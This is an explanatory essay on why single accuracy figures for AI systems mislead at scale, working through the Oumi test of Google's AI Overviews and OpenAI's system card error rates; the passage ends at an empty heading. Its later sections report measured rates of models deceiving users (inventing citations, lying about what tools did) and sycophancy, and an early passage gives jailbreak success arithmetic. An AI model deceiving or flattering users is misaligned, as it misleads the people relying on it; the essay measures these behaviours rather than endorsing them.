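# Why aggregate accuracy claims mislead about the reliability of AI systems used at scale

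## What an error rate is and how it becomes a number of failures

An error rate is the share of a system's outputs that fail by a stated definition. Companies that offer AI products to the public often sum up reliability with a single error rate or its complement, accuracy, so a system that is 91% accurate has an error rate of 9%. The figure is an average over many different questions, and it usually comes from a test far smaller than a day's use. People still read it as a description of the whole product, and some multiply it by the number of uses to estimate total failures. This section introduces the terms and arithmetic needed to judge when a single average supports a claim about deployment, meaning the system as the public uses it.

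A query is whatever a user sends to the system, whether a search phrase or a long instruction. The system's response is a failure if it meets the testers' definition of failure. That definition may be narrow (the response breaks a content policy) or broad (it contains any false statement), so the same responses can have a tiny error rate under one definition and a large one under another. A popular product produces too many responses to check them all, so testers estimate the error rate from a sample of queries and responses.

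An error rate also depends on the unit of analysis, the thing being counted. Suppose every response contains ten factual claims, exactly one of them false. The same text then has an error rate of 10% per claim and 100% per response. A longer unit is more likely to contain a failure. If each response fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of conversations with twenty responses contain at least one failure, and a person who sends five queries a day gets about 18 failures a year.

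The traffic distribution is how often users send each kind of query. On a search engine, many queries are rare or entirely new. Debbie Weinstein, a Google executive, told a marketing festival in Hamburg that 15% of each day's Google searches have never been asked before. At Google's volume, that is roughly 2 billion searches a day that no test built from past searches could contain word for word. The distribution also changes over time. In May 2024, after its AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries that appear with search results) had produced some absurd answers, Google explained that practically no one had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before screenshots of the answer went viral. A sample of earlier traffic would have given that query almost no weight.

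Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a sound response on one run and a failing response on the next. The per-query failure probability is the chance that a particular query gets a failing response on any given run. Testers can estimate it by sampling many responses to the query and calculating the share that fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the elicitation probability. They found that many queries have a probability above zero but below 1%, including requests for dangerous information that the model refuses on most runs. A tester who tries such a query once will most likely record a pass. If the probability is 0.5% and a million people each send the query once, about 5,000 of them will get a failing response.

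### The central formula

To get from probabilities to a number of failures, sort the queries into kinds. Each kind has a share of traffic, w, and a failure probability, p, which is the average of the per-query probabilities within it, weighted by how often users send each query. The expected number of failures is the number of queries, N, times the sum over all kinds of traffic share times failure probability:

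**Expected failures = N × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)**

The sum in brackets is the error rate of the deployed system. It can hide large differences between types of question. Suppose 95% of queries are everyday questions, on which the system fails 0.5% of the time, and the other 5% are health questions, on which it fails 10.5% of the time. The overall error rate is then 1%, and a billion queries produce 10 million failures, of which 5.25 million concern health. If the share of health questions doubles to 10%, perhaps during an epidemic, the error rate rises to 1.5% and the failures to 15 million, even though the model has not changed.

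Failures also differ in what they cost. Expected harm adds a severity factor, s, to each kind:

**Expected harm = N × (w₁p₁s₁ + w₂p₂s₂ + … + wₖpₖsₖ)**

If a failed health answer does twenty times the damage of a failed everyday answer, health questions account for about 96% of the expected harm in the original example, even though they make up 5% of the traffic. Choosing severity factors is a judgement that people will dispute, but leaving them out is the same as setting every factor to 1, which is also a judgement.

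For a system that receives one billion queries a day, the first formula gives these daily totals:

| Error rate | Expected failures a day |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000,000 |
| 1% | 10,000,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 7 million | about 143 |

The last rate is close to one Google published in 2024, when it reported content policy violations on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that showed an AI Overview. The 143 applies to real traffic only if we interpret Google's figure generously, because a count of unique queries treats a query sent by a million people the same as a query sent by one person.

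"Expected" here means the average over many days. If failures occur independently, a system with an expected 143 failures a day will have between about 120 and 166 on most days. If the failures come from a handful of queries and one of those queries suddenly becomes popular, the daily count can jump far outside that range.

For some failures the total matters less than whether any happen at all. A single set of working instructions for a weapon may be one too many. If each query fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all N queries pass with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

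**Chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^N**

If a system fails on average on one in 7 million queries, a thousand queries have about a 0.014% chance of producing at least one failure. The chance rises to 13% for a million queries and 63% for 7 million. With a billion queries, at least one failure is almost certain.

Jones and colleagues use a more general version in which each query has its own failure probability. They multiply together the chances that each query passes and subtract the product from 1 to get the chance of at least one failure. For a fixed set of queries, using the average failure probability in the simpler formula can understate this chance but never overstate it. For example, if one query always fails and another never does, their average failure probability is 50%, so the simpler formula gives a 75% chance of at least one failure, when the true chance is 100%.

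### What a sample adds

The error rates so far have been given, but in practice testers must estimate them from a sample, and the estimate depends partly on which queries the sample happens to include. If testers draw 1,000 responses at random from real traffic and find ten failures, the estimated error rate is 1%. A second sample of the same size from the same traffic might well contain seven failures, or thirteen.

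A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as the range of true rates that are compatible with the sample at a stated level, usually 95%. For ten failures in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. One way to find the ends is to calculate which true rates would make the result unlikely. A sample of this size would contain ten or more failures only one time in forty if the true rate were 0.48%, and ten or fewer only one time in forty if it were 1.83%.

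The uncertainty in an error rate carries over to the number of failures calculated from it. For each billion queries, the same test is compatible with anything from 5 million to 18 million failures, so a headline of "10 million errors a day" would suggest more precision than the sample supports. A larger sample narrows the interval slowly, because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. A hundred failures in 10,000 responses give a range of about 0.8% to 1.2%, so ten times as much grading makes the interval about a third as wide. A test with no failures also has an interval with an upper end above zero, and industrial inspectors have long had rules for calculating that upper end.

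The interval accounts only for chance variation in which queries were sampled. It assumes that the testers sampled at random from the traffic they want to describe and graded each response correctly. If they wrote the queries themselves or took them from a public benchmark, the calculation still produces an interval, but for the error rate on that collection of queries. Collecting more queries of the same sort narrows the interval without bringing it any closer to the error rate in deployment.

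### How many queries there are

The other number in the formula, N, is also less certain than it looks. Google's own count, given in *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025), was more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day, based on internal data from January 2025. That count is now a minimum, because search use has grown since. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October 2026 that search queries were growing faster than at any time in five years (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (Mohan, 2026) reports that queries in AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, have more than doubled every quarter since its launch in 2025.

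The number of searches is not the number of AI responses, since only some searches show an AI Overview. For its AI features, Google mostly publishes numbers of users, which count someone who opens an app once a month the same as someone who uses it all day. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than 1 billion for AI Mode. The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, passed 1 billion monthly users in the autumn. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, notes that Alphabet's results contain no figure for daily use. Pichai did report that daily requests to the app had grown more than sevenfold in a year, but without a starting number, that growth factor can't be used in the formula.

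OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT have the same gap. The last daily count is from July 2025, when users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from about 1 billion the previous December, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. ChatGPT then had a little over 500 million weekly users. By November 2026 it had 1.2 billion, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with OpenAI's Adam Fry. If each weekly user still sends about five prompts a day, the total is now near 6 billion. This is a rough guess because the number of prompts per user can change. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, which draws on a 0.1% sample of recent accounts, found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

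If testers find ten failures in 1,000 chatbot responses, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 1.8%. If the chatbot receives between 2.5 and 6 billion prompts a day, it could produce between 12.5 million and 108 million failures a day. A company could fairly report the test result as "99% accurate" at either total.

Unclear definitions make the count even less certain. OpenAI also announced in 2026 that it had passed 1 billion active users, but CTV News noted that this total covers all of its AI products, including the programming assistant Codex. In the interview that ClawBeat summarised, Fry put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about 20% of Google's volume, which would be at least 2.7 billion a day based on the 2025 figure for Google. OpenAI counts a search each time a user's question triggers a web search in ChatGPT, which may not match what Google counts as a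 search. Google's unit is also becoming less distinct, since Pichai described Search as "less about individual queries" and more like a continuing conversation. Multiplying a per-query error rate by a number of conversations or users gives a total with no clear meaning.

Whatever the exact volumes, tests use far fewer queries than deployed systems receive. Jones and colleagues say that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At 13.7 billion searches a day, Google receives a thousand searches in about six thousandths of a second.

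Two things can make a test miss failures that later appear in use. One is distribution shift, where deployment queries differ in kind from test queries. Developers can partly address this by testing on queries from an early release to a limited group of users. The other is the larger number of queries in deployment, which matters even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Suppose each attempt at a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safety training, has a one in 10,000 chance of working. A test of 100 attempts will reveal a success about 1% of the time, while 10,000 attempts by the public will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

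Ordinary errors follow the same arithmetic. A system that fails once in a million queries will fail about 1,000 times over a billion queries. In a thousand-query test, it will show no failures 999 times out of 1,000, so the test will rarely distinguish it from a system that never fails.

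## Counting wrong answers in Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 The New York Times reported that Google's AI Overviews were right about nine times out of ten, and that at Google's volume this meant tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Oumi, an AI startup, had tested the Overviews at the newspaper's request. Other outlets repeated the count of wrong answers, sometimes with a different number or unit of time. A syndicated copy of the article, The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reports that Overviews were 85% correct in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and 91% correct in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3.

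### What Oumi measured

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with reference answers) that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the benchmark's 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question has a single answer that should not change over time, and a second annotator had to reach the same answer independently. To make the questions hard, annotators checked responses from four OpenAI models while writing each one and kept it only if at least one response was wrong.

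*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the Overviews were collected and graded. An automated browser entered each question into Google Search and, if no Overview appeared, waited a minute and tried again several times. When one appeared, the program took a screenshot, converted the image to text and downloaded the passages that the Overview cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the Overview with the reference answer and graded it correct or incorrect. A second model, Oumi's HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported each claim. Both models make mistakes, and Oumi checked only small samples of their judgments by hand.

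Each Overview is graded only on the fact the question asked for. Search Engine Land's follow-up report, *Google AI Overviews*, mentions an Overview that gave Dick Drago's age at death correctly but got the date wrong. That answer would count as correct on a question about his age. So 91% is the share of Overviews that answered the question correctly, and other sentences in them may still be false.

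For Gemini 3, Oumi published a breakdown of 1,609 Overviews. Of these, 137 gave the wrong answer, 842 gave the right answer but made at least one claim that the cited passages did not support, and 630 were right and fully supported. Oumi's results give three error rates:

| What counts as a failure | Unit of analysis | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to the question is wrong | Overview | 9% |
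| The cited passages do not support the claim | Claim | 33% |
| The answer is wrong or any claim is unsupported | Overview | 61% |

Webb's title puts the untrustworthy share at 50%, but by the post's own definition of trustworthy (correct and fully supported) it is 61%.

An unsupported claim may well be true, since the cited page may just leave it out. The rate of unsupported claims also depends on how finely the graders divide the text. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews and found 11% unsupported, a third of Oumi's rate. But it split each Overview into about 13 claims on average, while Oumi split each into about three. The two studies nearly agree on the share of Overviews with at least one unsupported claim, which was 58% for Xu and colleagues and between 52% and 61% for Oumi. The agreement may be partly luck, because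 the queries were different and Xu and colleagues searched the full text of each cited page, while Oumi used only the linked passages. In Xu and colleagues' larger study, cited sources directly contradicted only 2.7% of the claims.

### The questions that dropped out

News reports said the test covered 4,326 searches, the number of questions in SimpleQA. The published breakdown for Gemini 3 covers 37% of them. Oumi analysed an Overview only if every citation linked to a specific passage on a web page and the program could find that passage. Oumi excluded any Overview that cited a PDF and any question for which Google showed no Overview after repeated attempts.

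For a random sample of n responses with error rate p, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 137 errors in 1,609 Overviews, p is 8.5% and the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 7.2% to 9.9%.

That interval is valid only if the 1,609 questions are a random sample of the benchmark, and they are not. They are the questions for which Google cited neatly linked passages. Google may well be more accurate on these, since a question whose answer is in one easily found sentence is probably easier to get right than one whose answer is buried in a PDF. If Google showed an Overview for all 2,717 missing questions and got 15% of them wrong, the error rate for the whole benchmark would be 12.6%. If it got only 5% of them wrong, the rate would be 6.3%. Both figures lie outside the interval, and the 1,609 results can't rule out either.

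The retries may also have given Oumi's sample more borderline cases than users see. Google says it shows Overviews where it has high confidence in their quality, but a question that brings up an Overview on one attempt in four can enter the sample just like one that always does.

The comparison between the two models rests on far fewer questions, the 158 that had usable Overviews and citations in both rounds. On these, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of Overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. The five-point gain in accuracy is about eight questions. If eleven questions went from wrong to right and three went from right to wrong, for instance, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 17. The fall in correct and fully supported Overviews was about 22 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance. Both models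 also did better on the 158 questions than in the headline figures, so questions that pass the citation filter twice may be easier than the rest.

Another widely repeated result may also come from the small matched set. The Times article in The Star reports that the share of correct answers with inadequate sources rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's breakdown of the 158 questions gives the same two percentages as shares of all answers. The corresponding shares of correct answers would be about 42% and 60%.

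### From an error rate to an hourly count

The number of wrong answers an hour is the number of searches an hour multiplied by the share that show an Overview and by the error rate of those Overviews. Google reports at least 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour. If every search showed an Overview and 9% of Overviews were wrong, Google would publish about 51 million wrong answers an hour. The first row of the table shows how the total falls when fewer searches show an Overview. The error rates in the other rows are assumptions, since ordinary searches may be easier than SimpleQA questions.

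| Error rate | 100% of searches show an Overview | 50% do | 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (SimpleQA questions) | 51 million an hour | 26 million | 10 million |
| 3% | 17 million | 8.6 million | 3.4 million |
| 1% | 5.7 million | 2.9 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 571,000 | 285,000 | 114,000 |

The Times didn't give the share of searches that show an AI Overview, and journalists who redid the calculation made different assumptions. TechSpot got 57 million wrong answers an hour, which is 10% of all searches. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, assumed a share of 50%, stated that assumption, and got 616 million a day. Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026), applied the error rate to all Google searches and got tens of millions a day, but the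 correct result is about 1.2 billion. Search Engine Land reported "millions" a day at the top of its article and "tens of millions" an hour a few lines later.

Estimates of the share of searches with an AI Overview differ partly because Google now shows them more often. Pew Research Center found Overviews on 18% of the searches it recorded in March 2025. By July 2026, the web analytics firms Similarweb and Semrush estimated the share at about 43% and 48%, respectively, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

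How often Overviews appear also depends on the choice of queries. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) got an Overview for 51.5% of 5,000 queries from real users in December 2025, but for only 8.1% of trending queries. That helps explain why Xu and colleagues saw Overviews on just 13.7% of the trending queries they used in March and April 2026. More than half of their 55,393 queries were about sport.

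The closest match for Oumi's February test is a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recorded the searches of about a thousand Americans in January and February 2026 and found that about 42% triggered an Overview. Because they counted actual searches, each query was weighted by how often people made it. With an error rate of 9%, a 42% share gives about 22 million wrong answers an hour, or between 17 and 24 million across Oumi's sampling interval. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer in the United States, while the 5 trillion searches are worldwide, but the Times's "tens of millions" is still reasonable arithmetic if 9% is the right error rate for ordinary searches.

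There is little reason to think the 9% error rate applies to all Overviews. Suppose 5% of Overviews answer obscure factual questions like those in SimpleQA, with 9% of them wrong, and the other 95% answer easier queries, with 1% of them wrong. The overall error rate is then 1.4%. If 42% of searches show an Overview, the estimated number of wrong answers drops from 22 million an hour to 3.4 million. Varying that 42% share within the plausible range for early 2026 changes the total much less.

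The error rate also has to be measured on searches that show an Overview, and Overviews appear more often on longer searches and on questions. Pew found them on 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. Among the trending queries, Xu and colleagues found them on 65% of those phrased as questions and under 10% of the rest. An accuracy test on a random sample of all searches would therefore give too much weight to short lookups that rarely show an Overview.

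### Google's objections

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes". Google complained that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and, in Adriance's words, "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google."

OpenAI had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, looked into the disagreements and estimated that about 3% of the benchmark was faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous or reputable sources contradicted each other. That is large relative to the 9% error rate Oumi found, and amounts to about 48 questions in a sample of 1,609. If the Overview was right on all 48 and the judge marked it wrong, about a third of the 137 recorded errors came from the benchmark, and the true error rate was about 5.5%. Faulty questions can also hide errors, because an Overview that repeats a mistaken reference answer is marked correct.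 If that happened on all 48, the true error rate was about 11.5%.

The 3% may be too low. Google researchers built a cleaned version of the benchmark with 1,000 questions (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025, *SimpleQA Verified*). They found 119 near-duplicates about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Late in the process, they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, or 12%, because the answers were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. By then they had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which tend to include more faulty ones, so the 12% can't be applied to the whole benchmark.

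Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, the version Google prefers, differ by no more than about three percentage points. This is a weak defence because three points is a third of the disputed error rate. SimpleQA Verified is also meant for models that answer from memory, while Overviews draw on search results. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on it when models can use tools such as search, so Overviews might do noticeably better on the cleaned questions.

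The two benchmarks also produce similar scores partly because Google made the cleaned one harder. Correcting and removing faulty questions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4 out of 100. Google then dropped questions that all the leading models could answer, and the score fell to 55.6.

That last step makes SimpleQA Verified no better than the original as a sample of real searches. A third of SimpleQA's answers are dates and a quarter are names of people, and it leaves out every question that was easy for all four of OpenAI's models. Another Google benchmark has a similar problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes building one of its tests of factual recall from questions that had interested many users, then keeping only those that were still hard for models. Google is right that Oumi's questions do not represent its traffic, and Oumi's reply offers no evidence that they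 do. But Google has the search logs, and replacing one hard benchmark with another does not answer its own objection. Google's 2024 figure of one in 7 million queries does not answer it either, because it counts content policy violations, not wrong answers.

Some coverage made the same mistake with a Google figure. Chandler wrote that Gemini 3 gives incorrect information in 28% of queries. The 28% is the share of test questions that Gemini 3 got wrong without access to Google's search results.

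The real error rate for simple lookups is probably far below 9%. But SimpleQA also leaves out every question that lacks a single short answer, and Overviews can do badly on those. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions from an OpenAI benchmark and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. Graded against criteria that physicians had written for each question, the Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy. Where the physicians had listed a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22% of Overviews contained it. These questions, with a median length of 31 words, are not typical searches either, but the results show that a benchmark of short factual questions can miss the kinds of query on which Overviews fail most.

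### What users would otherwise have read

Even an exact count of wrong Overviews would not show whether Google's users end up worse informed. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* raised this objection. Oumi did not test whether people would have got better answers from ordinary search results, and websites contain mistakes too. Let p be the error rate of Overviews, and b the share of the same searches on which users would have come away with a wrong answer had there been no Overview. Then:

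**Extra wrong answers = searches × share with an Overview × (p − b)**

If p is 9% and an Overview appears on 42% of searches, the gross count is 22 million wrong answers an hour, whatever the baseline b is. Compared with having no Overviews, that is about 7 million more wrong answers an hour if b is 6%, and about 7 million fewer if b is 12%.

Two examples from the Times article suggest that the baseline could be better or worse, depending on the question. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. Google answered in an Overview that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail headline about it. Without the Overview, Punwasi would have seen the headline first. In the other example, Google was asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and its Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of the Overview's sources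 was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so someone who clicked through might have picked the wrong one too.

Researchers have compared the sources that Overviews cite with ordinary search results, which is easier than comparing what users learn from each. Xu and colleagues scored websites for credibility on a scale from 0 to 1. The sites that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for all the results on the first page. But the top result alone scored 0.78, slightly better than the Overview's sources for the same queries, so the comparison depends on how far down the page people read. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that the cited pages did worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six credibility criteria. Better sources also do not guarantee better answers. In the study of trending queries, the quality of an Overview's sources had little relation to whether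 they supported its claims.

Agarwal and Sen came closer to a real baseline by hiding Overviews from a random group of users for two weeks. On searches that would have shown an Overview, clicks on ordinary results rose from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. Afterwards, these users gave about the same ratings for result quality and ease of finding information as users who still had Overviews. These ratings measure satisfaction and don't capture errors that users did not notice.

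The objection is strongest against claims about harm. It does much less to weaken the claim that Google publishes many wrong answers at the top of its own results page, which is true regardless of what people would have read elsewhere. To measure the harm, researchers could repeat Agarwal and Sen's experiment with questions that have known answers and check what participants in each group believe afterwards. They would need to count participants who found no answer separately from those who believe a wrong one, because only the latter are misinformed.

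## What vendors' accuracy statements count

The companies that run AI systems have records that outside testers such as Oumi lack: the real queries, how often people send each one, and the responses. A company could use these records to publish a good estimate of its error rate. To judge that estimate, a reader needs to know what the company counted as a failure, whether it divided by claims, responses or users, and which queries it sampled and how many. If the company claims an improvement, the reader also needs to know the earlier rate. Few public statements include all of this.

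### Google's one in 7 million

In 2024, Google responded to complaints, mostly about wrong answers, by reporting fewer than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries. In the same post, Google described violations as information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so an AI Overview that gives the wrong year for the opening of Bob Marley's museum would not count.

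Google did not explain how it found the violations. Before launch it had tried to provoke bad answers, tested samples of typical queries and run Overviews on part of its search traffic. Just before giving the figure, it mentioned monitoring feedback and external reports. Reading 7 million Overviews at a minute each would take 58 people a year, so Google presumably relied on software or complaints, which both miss some violations. If Google caught only one violation in ten, the true rate could be as high as one in 700,000.

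Google's only statement about accuracy was that, in its tests, Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that quotes a passage from a web page above the search results. It gave no accuracy rate for either, and the comparison is reassuring only if snippets are rarely wrong, say 1% of the time rather than 10%.

### Wrong claims and wrong responses

OpenAI has published much more. With each major model it releases a system card, which describes the model's safety tests. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested factual accuracy on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. An AI grader with web access picked out the factual claims in each response and checked them. When people checked claims independently, they agreed with the grader 75% of the time.

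OpenAI reported two error rates for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. It found that 4.5% of claims had a minor or major error, and 4.8% of responses had at least one major error. The similarity of these numbers is misleading because a typical response contains several claims.

OpenAI also reported an average of 7.2 correct claims per response. If 4.5% of all claims are wrong, the average response has 7.2 / 0.955, or about 7.5, claims. If errors were independent, 29% of responses would contain at least one error, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n with p at 4.5% and n at 7.5. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other models OpenAI tested, which were gpt-5-main (the faster version of GPT-5) and two older models, o3 and GPT-4o.

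| Model | Wrong claims | Claims per response | Responses with a major error | Responses with any error, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 7.5 | 4.8% | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 22.0% | 70% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 6.5 | 11.6% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 20.6% | 66% |

The gap between 4.8% and 29% has two likely causes. The 4.8% figure leaves out responses with only minor errors, and errors cluster within responses. For example, a response that confuses two people with the same name may get the birthplace, employer and date of death all wrong.

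The published numbers limit what the share of responses with any error could be. If 4.5% of claims are wrong and a response averages 7.5 claims, a hundred responses contain about 34 wrong claims. If each were in a different response, 34% of responses would have an error. The share can't be below 4.8%, since that many have a major error. If errors came in threes, it would be about 11%. Many of the wrong claims were probably minor, because clustering alone is unlikely to explain why so few responses have a major error. If all 34 were major, they would have to fall in fewer than five responses, with about seven in each, which is nearly every claim in an average response.

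OpenAI also tested gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA without web access and found a "hallucination rate" of 40%. (A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.) On two public sets of prompts that ask for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, OpenAI found that between 0.6% and 1.0% of the model's claims were wrong when it could browse the web. OpenAI could therefore accurately describe the same model as wrong less than 1%, about 5% or 40% of the time.

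The SimpleQA result also depends on whether the denominator includes questions that a model declines to answer. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini had a hallucination rate of 26%, compared with 40% for the larger model. But it answered only about 48% of the questions, 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, so more than half of its answers were wrong. The larger model answered about 95% of the questions and got 42% of its answers wrong. A user who relies on whatever answer appears is better off with the larger model, despite its higher hallucination rate.

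### From messages to people

A rate per response can also be converted to a rate per user. The prompt and user counts from mid-2025 suggest that the average weekly ChatGPT user sent about 35 prompts a week. If all 35 went to gpt-5-thinking and 4.8% of responses had a major error, that user would get an average of 1.7 responses with major errors a week. If the errors were independent, 82% of these users would get at least one each week. The real share is probably lower, because errors are concentrated among people who ask about difficult subjects.

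OpenAI has published rates per message and per user, but they measure signs of distress in users rather than errors by the model. In its October 2025 blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, the company estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, 0.05% is 1.25 million messages a day.

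If those messages were spread at random among users who each sent 35 a week, about 1.7% of users would send at least one, which is eleven times the reported share. Part of the difference arises because the figure for users counts only explicit signs. The rest is probably because some people send many such messages.

No fixed factor converts a share of messages into a share of users. OpenAI's estimates for possible psychosis or mania were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, a ratio of seven to one. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates were 0.15% and 0.03%, a ratio of five to one.

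The percentages in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly in actual use. The addendum says an update cut responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%, but doesn't give the starting level. It also reports scores on a new test of conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The earlier version of the model responded acceptably in 27% of cases and the updated version in 93%.

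OpenAI's test error rates cannot be applied to its users as a whole, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the rates do not represent average traffic. Applying the old model's 73% failure rate to the 560,000 people a week (0.07% of users) who show possible signs of psychosis or mania would wrongly suggest that it failed about 400,000 people a week.

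### Why companies test on hard cases

OpenAI still tested factual accuracy on prompts representative of ordinary conversations for its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2. The update reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking, with web browsing, got fewer than 1% of claims wrong in each of five areas, including law, finance and current events.

Even with representative prompts, rates from different cards may not be comparable. Aigazine, an AI news site, read the charts for GPT-5.2 as showing that the older GPT-5 Thinking made errors in 1.1% of claims and major errors in 7.3% of responses. In August the figures had been 4.5% and 4.8%. If Aigazine read the charts correctly, the rate per claim fell by three quarters while the rate per response rose by half, for nominally the same model. A change in the prompts, the grader or the way it divides text into claims is a more likely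 explanation than a change in the model. The newer two figures are compatible only if responses averaged at least 6.6 claims, and that minimum assumes every error was major and in a different response.

By July 2026, OpenAI was using a different kind of sample. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it tested factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors. It used the same kind of sample that September for the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and warned that the resulting error rates would be much higher than those in real use. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also forecast the rates of some other failures in ordinary traffic, such as 8.6 violations of its harassment policy per 100,000 conversation turns. But neither card's hallucination section gives an overall rate of factual errors in ordinary use, which the GPT-5 card had provided.

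OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations taken from real use, mainly because recent models did almost perfectly on the older safety tests, so small improvements no longer showed up in the scores.

Detecting an improvement takes far fewer conversations on the hard set than in ordinary traffic. On the harassment part of the hard set, GPT-5.2 Thinking gave unacceptable responses in 14% of cases. Its successor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, performed about as well on the hard set overall, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of the newer model's outputs in ordinary traffic would comply with the harassment policy. That leaves a failure rate of 0.047%, about 300 times lower. For an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved the failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 300 conversations per model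 if the old rate is 14%, and about 100,000 if it is 0.047%.

A hard test is therefore an efficient way to compare models, but its results can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary use without further evidence. The factor of 300 for harassment does not apply to other failures. By OpenAI's definition of deception, which includes inventing citations and lying about what tools had done, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of real traffic and 5.4% of a set of adversarial prompts, a ratio of only 3.4. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was 1.5.

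In one case, OpenAI converted the score on a hard test into an estimate for ordinary use. The test measures whether a model gives answers with harmful stereotypes depending on whether the user has a typically male or female name. OpenAI reasoned that the test's prompts were "an order of magnitude more difficult" than ordinary traffic, so it divided the score by ten to estimate bias in typical use. It did not show how it had arrived at ten. Three months later, in the GPT-5.4 card, it said only that it expected less bias in typical use.

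Relative improvements sometimes carry over better from tests to real use. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o on a fixed set of difficult conversations. In early trials on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The match was poorer for deception, which fell by 79% in real traffic and 54% on the adversarial set between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

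Tests built from conversations flagged by users can also favour the newer model. If two models each get 5% of prompts wrong, but not the same prompts, a test made up of the older model's known mistakes will make the newer one look much more accurate. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the errors users had flagged significantly less often. A model that mostly made different mistakes would produce a similar pattern.

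### Improvements without a starting point

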